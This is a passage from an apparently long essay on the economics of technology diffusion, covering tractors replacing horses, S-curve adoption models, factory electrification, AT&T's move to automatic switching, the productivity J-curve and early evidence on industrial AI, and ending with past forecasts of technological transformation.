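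Olmstead and Rhode put more weight on how farms and markets changed along with the machine. Large farms had more work for a tractor, but buying a tractor also let a farmer work more land. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had expanded, by about 120 acres on average. Others ploughed for their neighbours to spread the cost. As tractors replaced horses, the prices of horses and feed fell, which made keeping horses more attractive to farmers who hadn't yet switched. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value in real terms. In California, Caterpillar dealers took horses in part-exchange for tractors and shipped them to the South, where tractors were still rare.

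The two accounts differ on how much horse prices mattered. Manuelli and Seshadri fixed them at their 1910 level and found hardly any effect on the spread of tractors, because buying the animal was a small part of the cost of using it. This is good evidence against the idea that cheap horses alone caused the delay, but weaker evidence against Olmstead and Rhode's full argument, which also relies on cheaper feed, the main expense of keeping a horse. Even in Olmstead and Rhode's own estimates, growth in cropland per farm explains only about 8 per cent of the rise in tractor adoption (measured as the log of the odds that a farm had one). Falling tractor and fuel prices relative to wages explain another 22 per cent. Most of the rest is a general trend over time, which includes the spread of information and improvements in tractors that they couldn't measure.

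Wages and quality therefore seem to be the larger part of the explanation, though the frictionless model's fit is weaker evidence for this than it first appears. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, so only the years in between test it. The model also predicts a much steeper fall in horse numbers after 1940 than occurred. Affection may explain some of the difference. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, and inspected slaughterhouses took only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that left farms in 1940.

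Tractors replaced horses slowly, but the effects were still very large. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors had eliminated the work of about 1.7 million people, equal to 24 per cent of the farm workforce that remained. Tractors also freed 79 million acres of cropland that had fed working animals. By 1999 American farms had more horses than in 1960, almost all of them for recreation.

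### How old technologies get better or cheaper

An old technology can improve or become cheaper after a new one appears, though people who compare the two often assume that the old one will stay as it is. Selective breeding made horses heavier and stronger in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and competition from tractors later made them cheaper.

*The Shock of the Old* gives examples from engineering. Alternating current beat direct current in the late nineteenth century, partly because it was cheaper to transmit. But engineers continued to develop direct current for special uses, and Britain and France used high-voltage direct current to connect their electricity networks under the Channel in 1961. Aircraft designers moved from wood to metal between the world wars, largely because they believed metal was the material of the future. Britain still built the Mosquito, a very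 successful wooden aircraft, during the Second World War.

These cases show that development can continue after a technology has lost its main market, but not that competition caused the improvement. Engineers might have made the same advances without a rival technology. The evidence on horses is clearer for prices than for quality, because most of the breeding gains that Olmstead and Rhode describe came before tractors were common. Either way, a forecaster who compares a new machine with the old technology's current price may overestimate how quickly people will switch.

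### Floppy disks in air traffic control

In November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began retiring the floppy disks it uses in air traffic control. Staff at more than 400 sites still used them to load data into the displays that controllers check for weather and other information, TechSpot reported in *It's almost 2027, and the FAA is finally replacing the floppy disks* (2026). According to *FAA Begins Replacing Floppy Disks in ATC Upgrade* (Ryan, 2026), new displays will replace four old systems at 435 facilities by the end of 2028.

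The disks are a small part of the problem. After an ageing system failed and shut down the national airspace in 2023, the FAA assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It judged 51 unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, according to GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2025), testimony from the federal audit office. An earlier report, GAO's *Air Traffic Control* (2024), listed 17 of the unsustainable systems as especially worrying. The FAA didn't expect to finish modernising some of them for at least ten years.

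Replacing an air traffic control system is expensive. Congress approved $12.5 billion in 2025, and that December the head of the FAA told the House of Representatives that the agency would need another $20 billion (Washington Examiner, *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*, 2026). The replacement rule helps explain the delay, but it doesn't show that the delay was wise, because airlines and passengers bear much of the cost when an old system fails. Suppose a system costs the FAA 8 to run and costs everyone else 2 in expected delays. The total cost is 10, so a replacement at 9 would be worthwhile, but the FAA would still spend less by keeping the old system. However, a new system can also fail, and controllers can't close the airspace for a month while engineers test it.

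Other parts of the American government rely on software of a similar age. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified the ten critical federal systems most in need of modernisation. GAO's *Information Technology* (2023) reports that they were between about 8 and 51 years old and together cost $337 million a year to operate and maintain. Several used old programming languages such as COBOL, which dates from 1959. These were the worst cases, so they are a poor guide to the average government computer.

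Software can outlast a horse because it doesn't age in the same way. When a horse dies, its owner has to buy a replacement, and so faces the same choice as the newcomer who compares 11 with 9. A program can run for as long as its owner can find working hardware and people who understand the code, so the owner may never be forced to decide whether to replace it. Changing the software may also mean changing everything connected to it. If AI tools make rewriting old code cheaper, the owner would still have to pay to test the new system and move people onto it.

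### When replacement is fast

Anyone who claims that old technologies normally persist has to account for those that disappear quickly. The switch from steam to diesel locomotives is a popular example, but it was fast only by some measures. An American manufacturer built the country's first diesel locomotive in 1924, but diesels didn't spread widely until the 1940s and 1950s. Manuelli and Seshadri cite an estimate that diesels took 25 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use, compared with 54 years for steam locomotives.

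Diesels used fuel more efficiently and needed less labour than steam locomotives, and wages rose sharply during the Second World War. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that this combination made steam too expensive to run, although they offer this as an illustration and don't test it with a full model. Railways could also run diesels on their existing track, whereas farmers at first needed new implements and sometimes more land to make full use of tractors.

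Digital cameras followed a similar course. Steven Sasson built one at Kodak in 1975, but film remained dominant until around the end of the century. Once digital cameras were good enough, photographers switched within a few years, and Nikon stopped making most of its film cameras in 2006. Film photographers had to pay for film and developing, while a digital picture cost almost nothing. Someone who took a lot of photographs could therefore soon recover the price of a digital camera, even if their old camera still worked.

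Hybrid corn spread faster still, taking between 4 and 12 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, according to figures that Manuelli and Seshadri take from the economist Zvi Griliches. Farmers who bought seed did so every year, so they had no old machine to use up. They could also try the new seed in one field before planting it everywhere. Rubber tyres were introduced on new tractors in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of the new tractors made in the United States had them. They took longer to spread across all the tractors in use, and in 1945 about 72 per cent of wheeled farm tractors had them.

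Replacement was fast when the old technology was expensive to keep using or had to be bought again regularly, and the new one did nearly the whole job without requiring many other changes. It was slower when owners had durable equipment that was cheap to run, or when the new technology could do only some of the work. The need to reorganise also slowed the electrification of factories and AT&T's replacement of its switchboard operators. A technology can move from the slow category to the fast one as it improves. Tractors were poor substitutes for horses in 1910, but by 1945 they could replace them completely on most farms.

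Under the rule, old equipment is safer from replacement than hired labour. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, describe the rapid mechanisation of cotton picking in the American South between 1949 and 1964. A planter who paid people to pick by hand had no expensive old machine to keep using, so nearly the whole cost of the old method was a running cost. People on wages also do many of the tasks that AI might take over. A firm may still need those people for other tasks, as farmers needed horses after they bought a tractor, but it has no purchase price to recover.

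## How long new technologies take to spread

Hybrid corn spread across American farms much faster than steam locomotives had through the railways. Economists compare such cases using a *diffusion curve*, which plots the share of potential users who have adopted a technology against time. The curve is usually S-shaped because adoption starts slowly, speeds up until about half of the eventual users have the technology, and then slows down.

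The classic study of these curves is about hybrid corn, which is grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred strains. The hybrid seed yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than ordinary seed. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) described each region's curve with three numbers: when hybrid corn took off, how fast it spread, and what share of the corn acreage it finally reached.

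Profit explained much of the difference in hybrid corn adoption between regions. A 15 to 20 per cent gain in yield adds more bushels on good land than on poor land, so farmers on good land switched faster. Farmers eventually planted hybrids on nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60 per cent of the acreage because they were profitable only on the better or irrigated fields. Sociologists had studied how farmers' personality and education affected adoption. Griliches thought these traits could help predict which farmers would switch first, but that they varied too little between regions to explain the wider pattern.

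### The arithmetic of the S-curve

The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function:

*Share of users at time t = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))*

K is the ceiling, b is the growth parameter, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. While a technology is rare, its use grows at a rate of nearly b per year. This rate falls as fewer non-users remain.

The time this takes follows from the ratio of people who have adopted to eventual users who haven't. On a logistic curve, that ratio grows at the constant rate b. It is 1 to 9 when use is at 10 per cent of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90 per cent, so it has to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, which gives a simple rule:

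*Years from 10 to 90 per cent = 4.39 / b*

On a logistic curve, a growth parameter of 0.15 a year means that adoption takes about 29 years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and 0.4 means about 11. Electric motors in American manufacturing spread at close to the slower rate. According to Synthesis' *Diffusion of New Technologies* (2011), they took nearly two decades to reach 5 per cent and another two to reach 50 per cent. The rise from 5 to 50 per cent implies a growth parameter of about 0.15.

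The rule leaves out the early years, which can be long. Going from 1 to 10 per cent takes another 16 years when b is 0.15 and 6 years when it is 0.4. It is also hard to estimate the ceiling from early figures. With b at 0.4, a technology that has reached 2 per cent of users is growing at about 39 per cent a year if everyone will eventually adopt it and about 37 per cent if only 30 per cent will, a difference few surveys could detect.

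### Why adoption starts slowly and tails off

Economists have several explanations for the S-shape, which Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) review in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization. One is that people learn about a technology from those who already use it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again once most people have learned. Iowa's farmers did need convincing, since Griliches reports that almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it.

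Another explanation combines falling prices with differences among users. Suppose a machine pays for itself only on farms above a certain size, and its price falls steadily. At first only a few very large farms would buy it. Once the price is low enough for farms of ordinary size, many would buy within a few years, leaving only the smallest without one. Adoption would follow an S-curve even if every farmer knew all about the machine from the first day. Competition can also flatten the end of the curve, since a firm may gain less from a technology that its rivals already have.

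A good fit therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because publicity can speed up adoption if people don't know a technology's benefits, but it won't help much if the technology is still too expensive for them. For corn, awareness and profitability were connected, because farmers noticed a large gain sooner than a small one. Griliches later described time in his logistic curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve advances with the calendar and contains no prices or measures of quality. Anyone who extends such a curve into the future assumes that whatever drove it so far will continue.

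### How long technologies take to reach a country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) estimates the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a particular country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average estimated lag was 45 years.

Countries rarely recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from later figures, such as the tonnage of merchant ships or the amount of electricity generated. In their model, these quantities rise steeply after a technology arrives and then settle into steadier growth. Of two countries that are otherwise alike, the one where this growth is slowing more sharply must have started more recently. For steam and motor ships, which Comin and Hobijn date from an American patent of 1788, the method puts their arrival in the United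 States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These dates are the ones that best fit each country's curve, so a steamship may well have docked in Lagos before 1959.

In nearly a third of cases, the method placed a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. In a working version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), the average lag was 47 years, but the median was 35 because some lags were extremely long. The standard deviation was 39 years, and differences between technologies explained about three times as much of the variation as differences between countries.

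The average is therefore a poor guide to any single technology. It measures when technologies arrived, not when they became widely used, and it includes many poor countries that got most technologies late. The study is thus no basis for expecting AI to take 45 years to spread through American offices.

Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. The average lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before the personal computer. They concede that it can't continue forever.

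### Earlier arrival, unequal use

A technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated arrival from extent of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They compared 17 rich countries, which they call Western although the group includes Japan, with the rest of the world.

Over two centuries, the times new technologies took to reach Western and other countries converged, while intensity of use diverged. By the fitted trend, a technology invented in 1820 typically reached Western countries after about 37 years and other countries after 79. For one invented in 1970, the figures are about 12 and 16. The average country used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western countries did, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. The trend in intensity fits the data much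 less closely than the trend in arrival times, and the date of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in intensity outside the West.

Comin and Mestieri put both patterns into a model of economic growth. Between 1820 and 2000 the ratio of Western to non-Western incomes grew 3.9-fold. In the model, differences in arrival and use alone produce a 2.9-fold increase. They don't try to explain why use diverged, but wages are probably part of the reason. Stokey (2021), in *Technology Diffusion*, points out that wages vary far more between countries than the cost of capital does, so a machine that saves labour is worth less where labour is cheap. American farmers faced the same calculation when they compared tractors with horses.

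Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They also found that the gap in intensity between developing and advanced economies had closed for recent mobile networks, and that intensity for 4G was 35 per cent higher in developing economies. But they measured these networks by the number of people living within range of a signal, which shows deployment rather than use, since someone within range may have no phone.

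### Measurement choices that change the answer

The choice of starting date can change the measured time a technology takes to spread by decades. In some parts of Alabama, hybrids made up less than a tenth of the corn planted until after 1948, thirty years after a breeder developed the basic method. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area, and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Alabama's farmers therefore look very slow when measured from the development of the method, but they had been able to buy suitable seed for only a few years.

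Fink and colleagues count from 1973 for electric cars, when General Motors developed a prototype, and get an average lag of 37 years. Electric taxis were already running in Berlin in 1907, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. For 4G, they count from its commercial launch in 2009 and get a lag of 2 years. If they had treated 4G as a later version of the mobile phone, which they date from 1973, the lag would have been 38 years.

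How far a technology appears to have spread depends as much on the unit counted as on the date. Iowa's farmers first tried hybrid seed on a small part of their land, so the share of farmers using it was higher than the share of acreage, and counting users overstated the change. Counting users would understate the spread of tractors, which by 1940 did most of the pulling on American farms although only a minority of farms had one. Surveys of AI can also differ depending on whether they count people, firms, hours of work or output.

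Studies of diffusion also tend to leave out failures. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a collection of 104, keeping major ones with good records in both rich and poor countries, which ruled out failures such as supersonic airliners. They assumed these 25 were representative of everything invented in the period. Their averages therefore show how long successful technologies took to spread, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely a technology is to succeed. Suppose half of new technologies never spread and the other half typically take 20 years. The chance that a new technology will be in wide use within 20 years is then only about one in four, because only about half of the successful ones will have spread by that time.

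### Is diffusion speeding up?

A popular chart of American households seems to show that people adopt each new product faster than the last. *Harvard Business Review* used a version of it to argue that the telephone took decades to reach half of households and the mobile phone five years or less. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) objects that the comparison is unfair. The first telephone owners had almost nobody to call, while the first mobile owners could call every existing telephone. Personal computers don't fit the pattern either:

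| Product | Years from 10 to 25% of US households | Years from 25 to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 | 6 |
| Television | 4 | 5 |
| Personal computer | 9 | 15 |

A fairer test compares similar products over a long period. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* studied 31 electrical household goods in the United States between 1923 and 1996. A product that reached 5 per cent of households in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its adoption ceiling, and one that reached 5 per cent in 1980 took half as long. Unemployment, rising purchasing power, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all of this acceleration, and no general trend towards faster adoption remained after allowing for them.

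Household goods are also a weak basis for predicting what firms will do. A family can buy a phone in an afternoon, whereas a new steelworks costs far more and takes years to build. Edwin Mansfield, in a study Griliches mentions, found that the size of the initial investment helped explain how fast industrial innovations such as diesel locomotives spread. If the older examples in a chart are mostly railways and ships and the newer ones are mostly gadgets, adoption will seem to accelerate even if neither group is spreading faster than it used to.

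Comin and Mestieri's results make it possible to check this by looking at industrial equipment separately.

| Technology | Date of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 14 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| Bessemer and open-hearth steel | 1855 | 68 |
| Electric arc furnace | 1907 | 48 |
| Oxygen steel furnace | 1950 | 13 |

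Lags fell sharply in steelmaking too, so the mixture of cheap and expensive goods can't be the whole explanation. Part of the fall may still come from the data. Comin and Hobijn used figures that end in 2003 and needed more than ten years of observations for each country, so a country that first went online in 1995 could not enter their average for the internet. Dropping late arrivals makes recent lags look shorter. This can't explain the whole trend, because even a country that first went online in 2003 would have had a lag of only 20 years.

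Some recent technologies were still slow to arrive. Fink and colleagues estimate average lags of 56 years for solar power, dated from the first silicon cell in 1954, and 23 years for wind power, dated from a large Danish turbine of 1978. There is good evidence that technologies now arrive faster on average, but it is an unreliable guide to any particular technology. It also doesn't establish that firms now move from first use to heavy use any faster.

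Existing equipment may explain much of the difference. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology faster if they already had its predecessor. A country with steelworks, for example, had somewhere to put an oxygen furnace. Reaction Wheel similarly argues that consumer goods spread slowly at the start of a wave of related inventions and quickly near the end, when the infrastructure is in place and people know how to use it. ChatGPT had these advantages, since people could try it free on devices they already owned.

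The electric knife spread quickly. It went on sale in the 1960s to households that already had electricity and many other appliances, and within about seven years a third of American households owned one. Many then stopped using it. The electric blender took about three times as long to reach the same share, and far more households have one today.

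## Why productivity gains wait for reorganisation

A factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor fairly easily, but most of the benefit came only after the owner had also rearranged the machines and, often, put up a new building. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Economists have since used this delay to explain why computers, and now AI, have been slow to raise productivity.

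### From one steam engine to a motor for every machine

A typical nineteenth-century factory ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts and shorter shafts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system's drawbacks using the accounts of engineers who worked with it. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

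Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electricity probably first drove factory machinery the following year. Early users replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in this way. The mill could now draw its power from a dam some distance upriver, but nothing changed on the factory floor.

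In the 1890s some factories adopted *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft that drove one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could stop one group without stopping the others, and the shafts could point in any direction, so a factory could have separate wings. Group drive typically used 20 to 25 per cent less coal than a steam engine that turned the shafts directly. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even a 25 per cent saving on coal cut the total cost by less than 1 per cent.

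*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor, so factories could arrange machines in the order of the work. Without shafts and belts overhead, they had room for travelling cranes and better lighting, and the building no longer had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a failed motor stopped only one of them. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts supplied many of these reports, so the figures probably overstate the typical gain, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

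Electric motors took over most factory power within thirty years, according to Devine's figures:

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | about 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These shares combine all three arrangements, so a motor turning the shafts for a thousand looms counts in the same way as one attached to a single lathe. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine infers from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War. In 1926, an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

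### Why factory owners waited

Paul David, the economist whose work on electrification Edgerton cites, thought the delay occurred mainly because replacing a serviceable factory didn't pay. He set out the argument with Gavin Wright in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Farmers kept their horses under the same replacement rule, but here it applied to a whole building full of equipment. An owner who wanted the full benefit of unit drive had to give up the shafts, many of the machines and perhaps the building, all of which still worked. Adding a few motors to the old factory was cheaper but achieved much less.

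Firms building new premises had no such equipment to lose, and Devine reports that electricity companies found them easier to win as customers. At the other extreme, a shoe factory in Maine used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

Unit drive also had to become cheaper and easier to install. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load, whereas machines sharing a motor did not all need full power at once. In 1901 toolmakers still built most machines to run from belts. Electricity was expensive for many firms until large power stations and regional networks lowered its price. In 1909 factories generated 64 per cent of the power for their motors, but by 1919 they bought 57 per cent of it from electricity companies.

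For many owners, unit drive became a good investment only in the 1920s, when power was cheaper, suitable machines were available and business conditions favoured building new plants. Owners who waited therefore weren't necessarily ignorant or timid.

### What caused the surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. According to figures that Devine reproduces, factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 8 per cent more capital and 5 per cent fewer hours of work.

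David and Wright found that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. An acceleration this broad suggests a common cause, such as electricity, which reached every industry. Capital per unit of output also fell in nearly all of these industries after rising for decades, as one would expect once factories no longer needed shafts and heavy buildings.

Electricity was one of several common causes. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers earned 50 to 70 per cent more per hour in real terms than they had a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and their workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading. David and Wright argue that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other, and they reject a purely technological explanation.

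Britain provides a partial test, because its factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and had caught up by the end of the 1930s. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, while capital per unit of output fell in every industry group. Real wages had jumped in Britain too. The similar pattern supports the view that electricity raised productivity, but the American surge was much larger, and David and Wright attribute some of the difference to America's high schools and its managers' long experience of high wages. Electricity alone may therefore have added much less than the 5 per cent a year that people associate with it.

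The timing also complicates the argument. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, when productivity grew slowly, and by 25 points in the following decade, when it surged. David and Wright can explain this if factories mostly used the earlier motors to turn shafts and reorganised only in the 1920s, but that explanation depends on the spread of unit drive, for which there are no comprehensive figures. Reorganisation is a plausible cause and fits the engineers' accounts, but the evidence for how much of the surge it explains is indirect.

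### Computers and the productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line quoted in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* American output per hour grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Economists called the combination of more computers and slower growth the productivity paradox.

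David responded by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. A firm that gave its clerks computers but kept its old procedures resembled a factory that used an electric motor to turn its old shafts. His longer version of the argument, *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that such changes are slow and that their course depends on events along the way.

It seemed too early to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided only 0.56 per cent of the services that businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. They reckon that the American economy was about as computerised in the late 1980s as its factories had been electrified at the start of the twentieth century. But they warn against treating the resemblance as a forecast, because it could be a coincidence, and the history of electricity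 couldn't establish that computers would ever produce a surge in productivity.

Productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s, to roughly twice its earlier rate, but slowed again in the mid-2000s. David was right that it was too soon to dismiss computers. The comparison with electricity was a poorer guide to what followed, since the high growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s, according to David and Wright, while the computer boom lasted only about ten years.

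### Telephone switching at AT&T

It is hard to tell from national statistics why a particular firm delays. Feigenbaum and Gross studied one of the largest firms, the telephone company AT&T, which took decades to replace its switchboard operators. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

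Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that AT&T was an unlikely laggard in automating. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s. It also had a strong motive, because more than half its workers were operators and it was struggling to recruit enough of them.

Almost everything else in AT&T's business relied on its telephone operators. They timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing and helped callers who didn't know a number. To replace them, AT&T needed new telephones, new directories, different accounting and sometimes new buildings, and it had to teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, so AT&T added letters to the dial. After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of operators fell by nearly half, while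 the number of clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers rose.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a firm might reject a machine that is cheaper at its own task. Suppose an activity such as billing involves two tasks, switching the call and writing the bill, and costs 100 before any savings. Using a machine saves 10 on each task. Doing both tasks the same way, by hand or by machine, saves 15 because the tasks then fit together.

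- With both tasks done by hand, the cost is 85.
- With a machine for switching only, it is 90.
- With machines for both, it is 65.

The firm would be much better off if it automated both tasks, but automating only one makes it worse off. A manager who automated only one could reasonably conclude that the machine was a mistake.

Reorganisation doesn't account for the whole ninety years. AT&T's early trials found that automatic switches were no better than operators, and the company did not recommend them for large cities until 1917. After that, the size of each local market mattered most. A network's possible connections grow roughly with the square of its subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion connections. Operators therefore became much more expensive in big cities, where machines could save the most. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study had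 at least partly automated, compared with 7 per cent of those outside the top 500. Catalina came last because, with about 2,000 people, it had little to gain.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it may have been under less pressure to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded investment in equipment, and that Britain and Australia took just as long under different rules. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison does little to rule out weak competition as a cause.

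Electrification, computers and telephone switching are only a few cases, and economists study them partly because the gains were slow. Feigenbaum and Gross note that hybrid corn required no dramatic changes in farming, and that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in medical practice. Gains can also come late for other reasons. Devine notes that factories replaced water power with steam without a major redesign, yet in Crafts's estimates steam's main effect on growth came some 80 years after Watt's patent, when engines used far less coal. The historical cases support the claim that reorganisation is likely to cause delay when a technology takes over a task that many other tasks depend on, but not a general rule that major technologies need decades of reorganisation.

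### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make a firm's productivity appear to fall when it hasn't. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers each make one unit of output. The firm then assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. Statisticians don't usually count new procedures as output, but if these procedures are worth the 10 units the firm gave up, its true productivity hasn't changed.

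Later all 100 workers go back to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now 15 per cent above where it began. This overstates the gain, because part of the increase is a return on the earlier investment in new procedures, which statisticians never recorded as capital. Official productivity figures are therefore too low while firms are building up this hidden capital and too high when they are benefiting from it.

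The early dip is weak evidence that gains are coming. A firm that wasted 10 workers' time on a useless technology would also make 90 units, and its statistics would look identical. A better test than waiting is to look at firms that have already reorganised. If a technology's benefits depend on reorganisation, these firms should be doing noticeably better. With electrification, manufacturers were already reporting large gains from electric driving in 1901, some twenty years before the national surge. If reorganised firms still show no such gains after many years, the technology itself is probably the problem.

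### A test on AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for a J-curve in individual factories and firms. They worked with the US Census Bureau on surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so the AI was mostly technology such as machine vision and software for scheduling, maintenance and quality control.

The researchers scored each factory in the 2021 survey on an index of how many kinds of AI it used and for what purposes. After adjusting for size, equipment, management and other software, they found that a factory one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity. Without these adjustments, factories with more AI looked more productive.

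Struggling factories might have been more likely to try AI, which would produce the same result even if AI did no harm. In a related paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that earlier productivity didn't predict AI use, so this is probably not the main explanation. They also compared about 55,000 manufacturers with their own past between 2012 and 2017, assuming that none had AI at the start, and found a loss of around 2 per cent for each standard deviation of AI use.

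A third method gave a far larger estimated loss of 44 per cent. It compared factories by whether their managers reported a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. This assumes that the obstacle affected productivity only by changing how much AI a factory used. The estimate applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having that expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample. It is also fragile, because factories that didn't report the obstacle used only about 8 per cent more AI, and the method attributes the whole productivity gap between the two groups to that difference. If their productivity also differed for some other reason, the estimate would magnify that difference many times. The abstract of an earlier version, also called *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, but the December version more cautiously describes this method as adding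 to "a collage of evidence". The losses of 1 or 2 per cent are a better guide to an ordinary factory.

The study also found signs of real disruption, rather than investment that the statistics had missed. McElheran and colleagues estimate, using the same fragile method, that AI led factories to hold more unfinished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people in the short run. Older factories lost the most. Abandoning useful management habits, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures, could explain about half of their loss.

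Manufacturers that were using AI by 2017 grew faster than others in sales, employment and output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in output per worker over the four years. This is the upward part of the J, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the dip because it includes only firms that survived until 2021. Suppose 100 equal firms adopted AI, 5 closed as a result and the other 95 each grew by an extra 2 per cent. Data on the survivors would show a gain, although the 100 firms together would be producing about 3 per cent less than they would have without AI.

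## How past forecasts of technological transformation fared

Nobody can yet check the forecast that AI's productivity gains are on their way, or the forecast that they aren't. But people have been predicting technological transformations for well over a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

### Transformations that never came

Railways, aeroplanes and bombers were supposed to bring world peace, but they didn't. *The Shock of the Old* lists similar promises. The vacuum cleaner would liberate women. Other new machines would dissolve the class system, make capitalist and socialist countries alike, and open careers to racial minorities, as chauffeurs in the motor age and as pilots in the air age.

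In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear power became a large industry, but its customers' electricity is still metered. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17 per cent in the 1990s and is now about 9 per cent.

Engineers built supersonic airliners, but very few people flew in them. Concorde entered service in 1976, fourteen carried passengers for two airlines, and the last retired in 2003. A prediction in 1960 that supersonic airliners would exist would have been right, but Harry Elmer Barnes was wrong to expect supersonic flight to help bring about a new industrial revolution.

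### The automation debate of the 1960s

In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Besides revolutions in weapons and human rights, it described one in "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machinery. The committee expected cybernation to give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while requiring less and less labour. It argued that jobs would then no longer be a workable way to distribute income, so the government should guarantee everyone an income.

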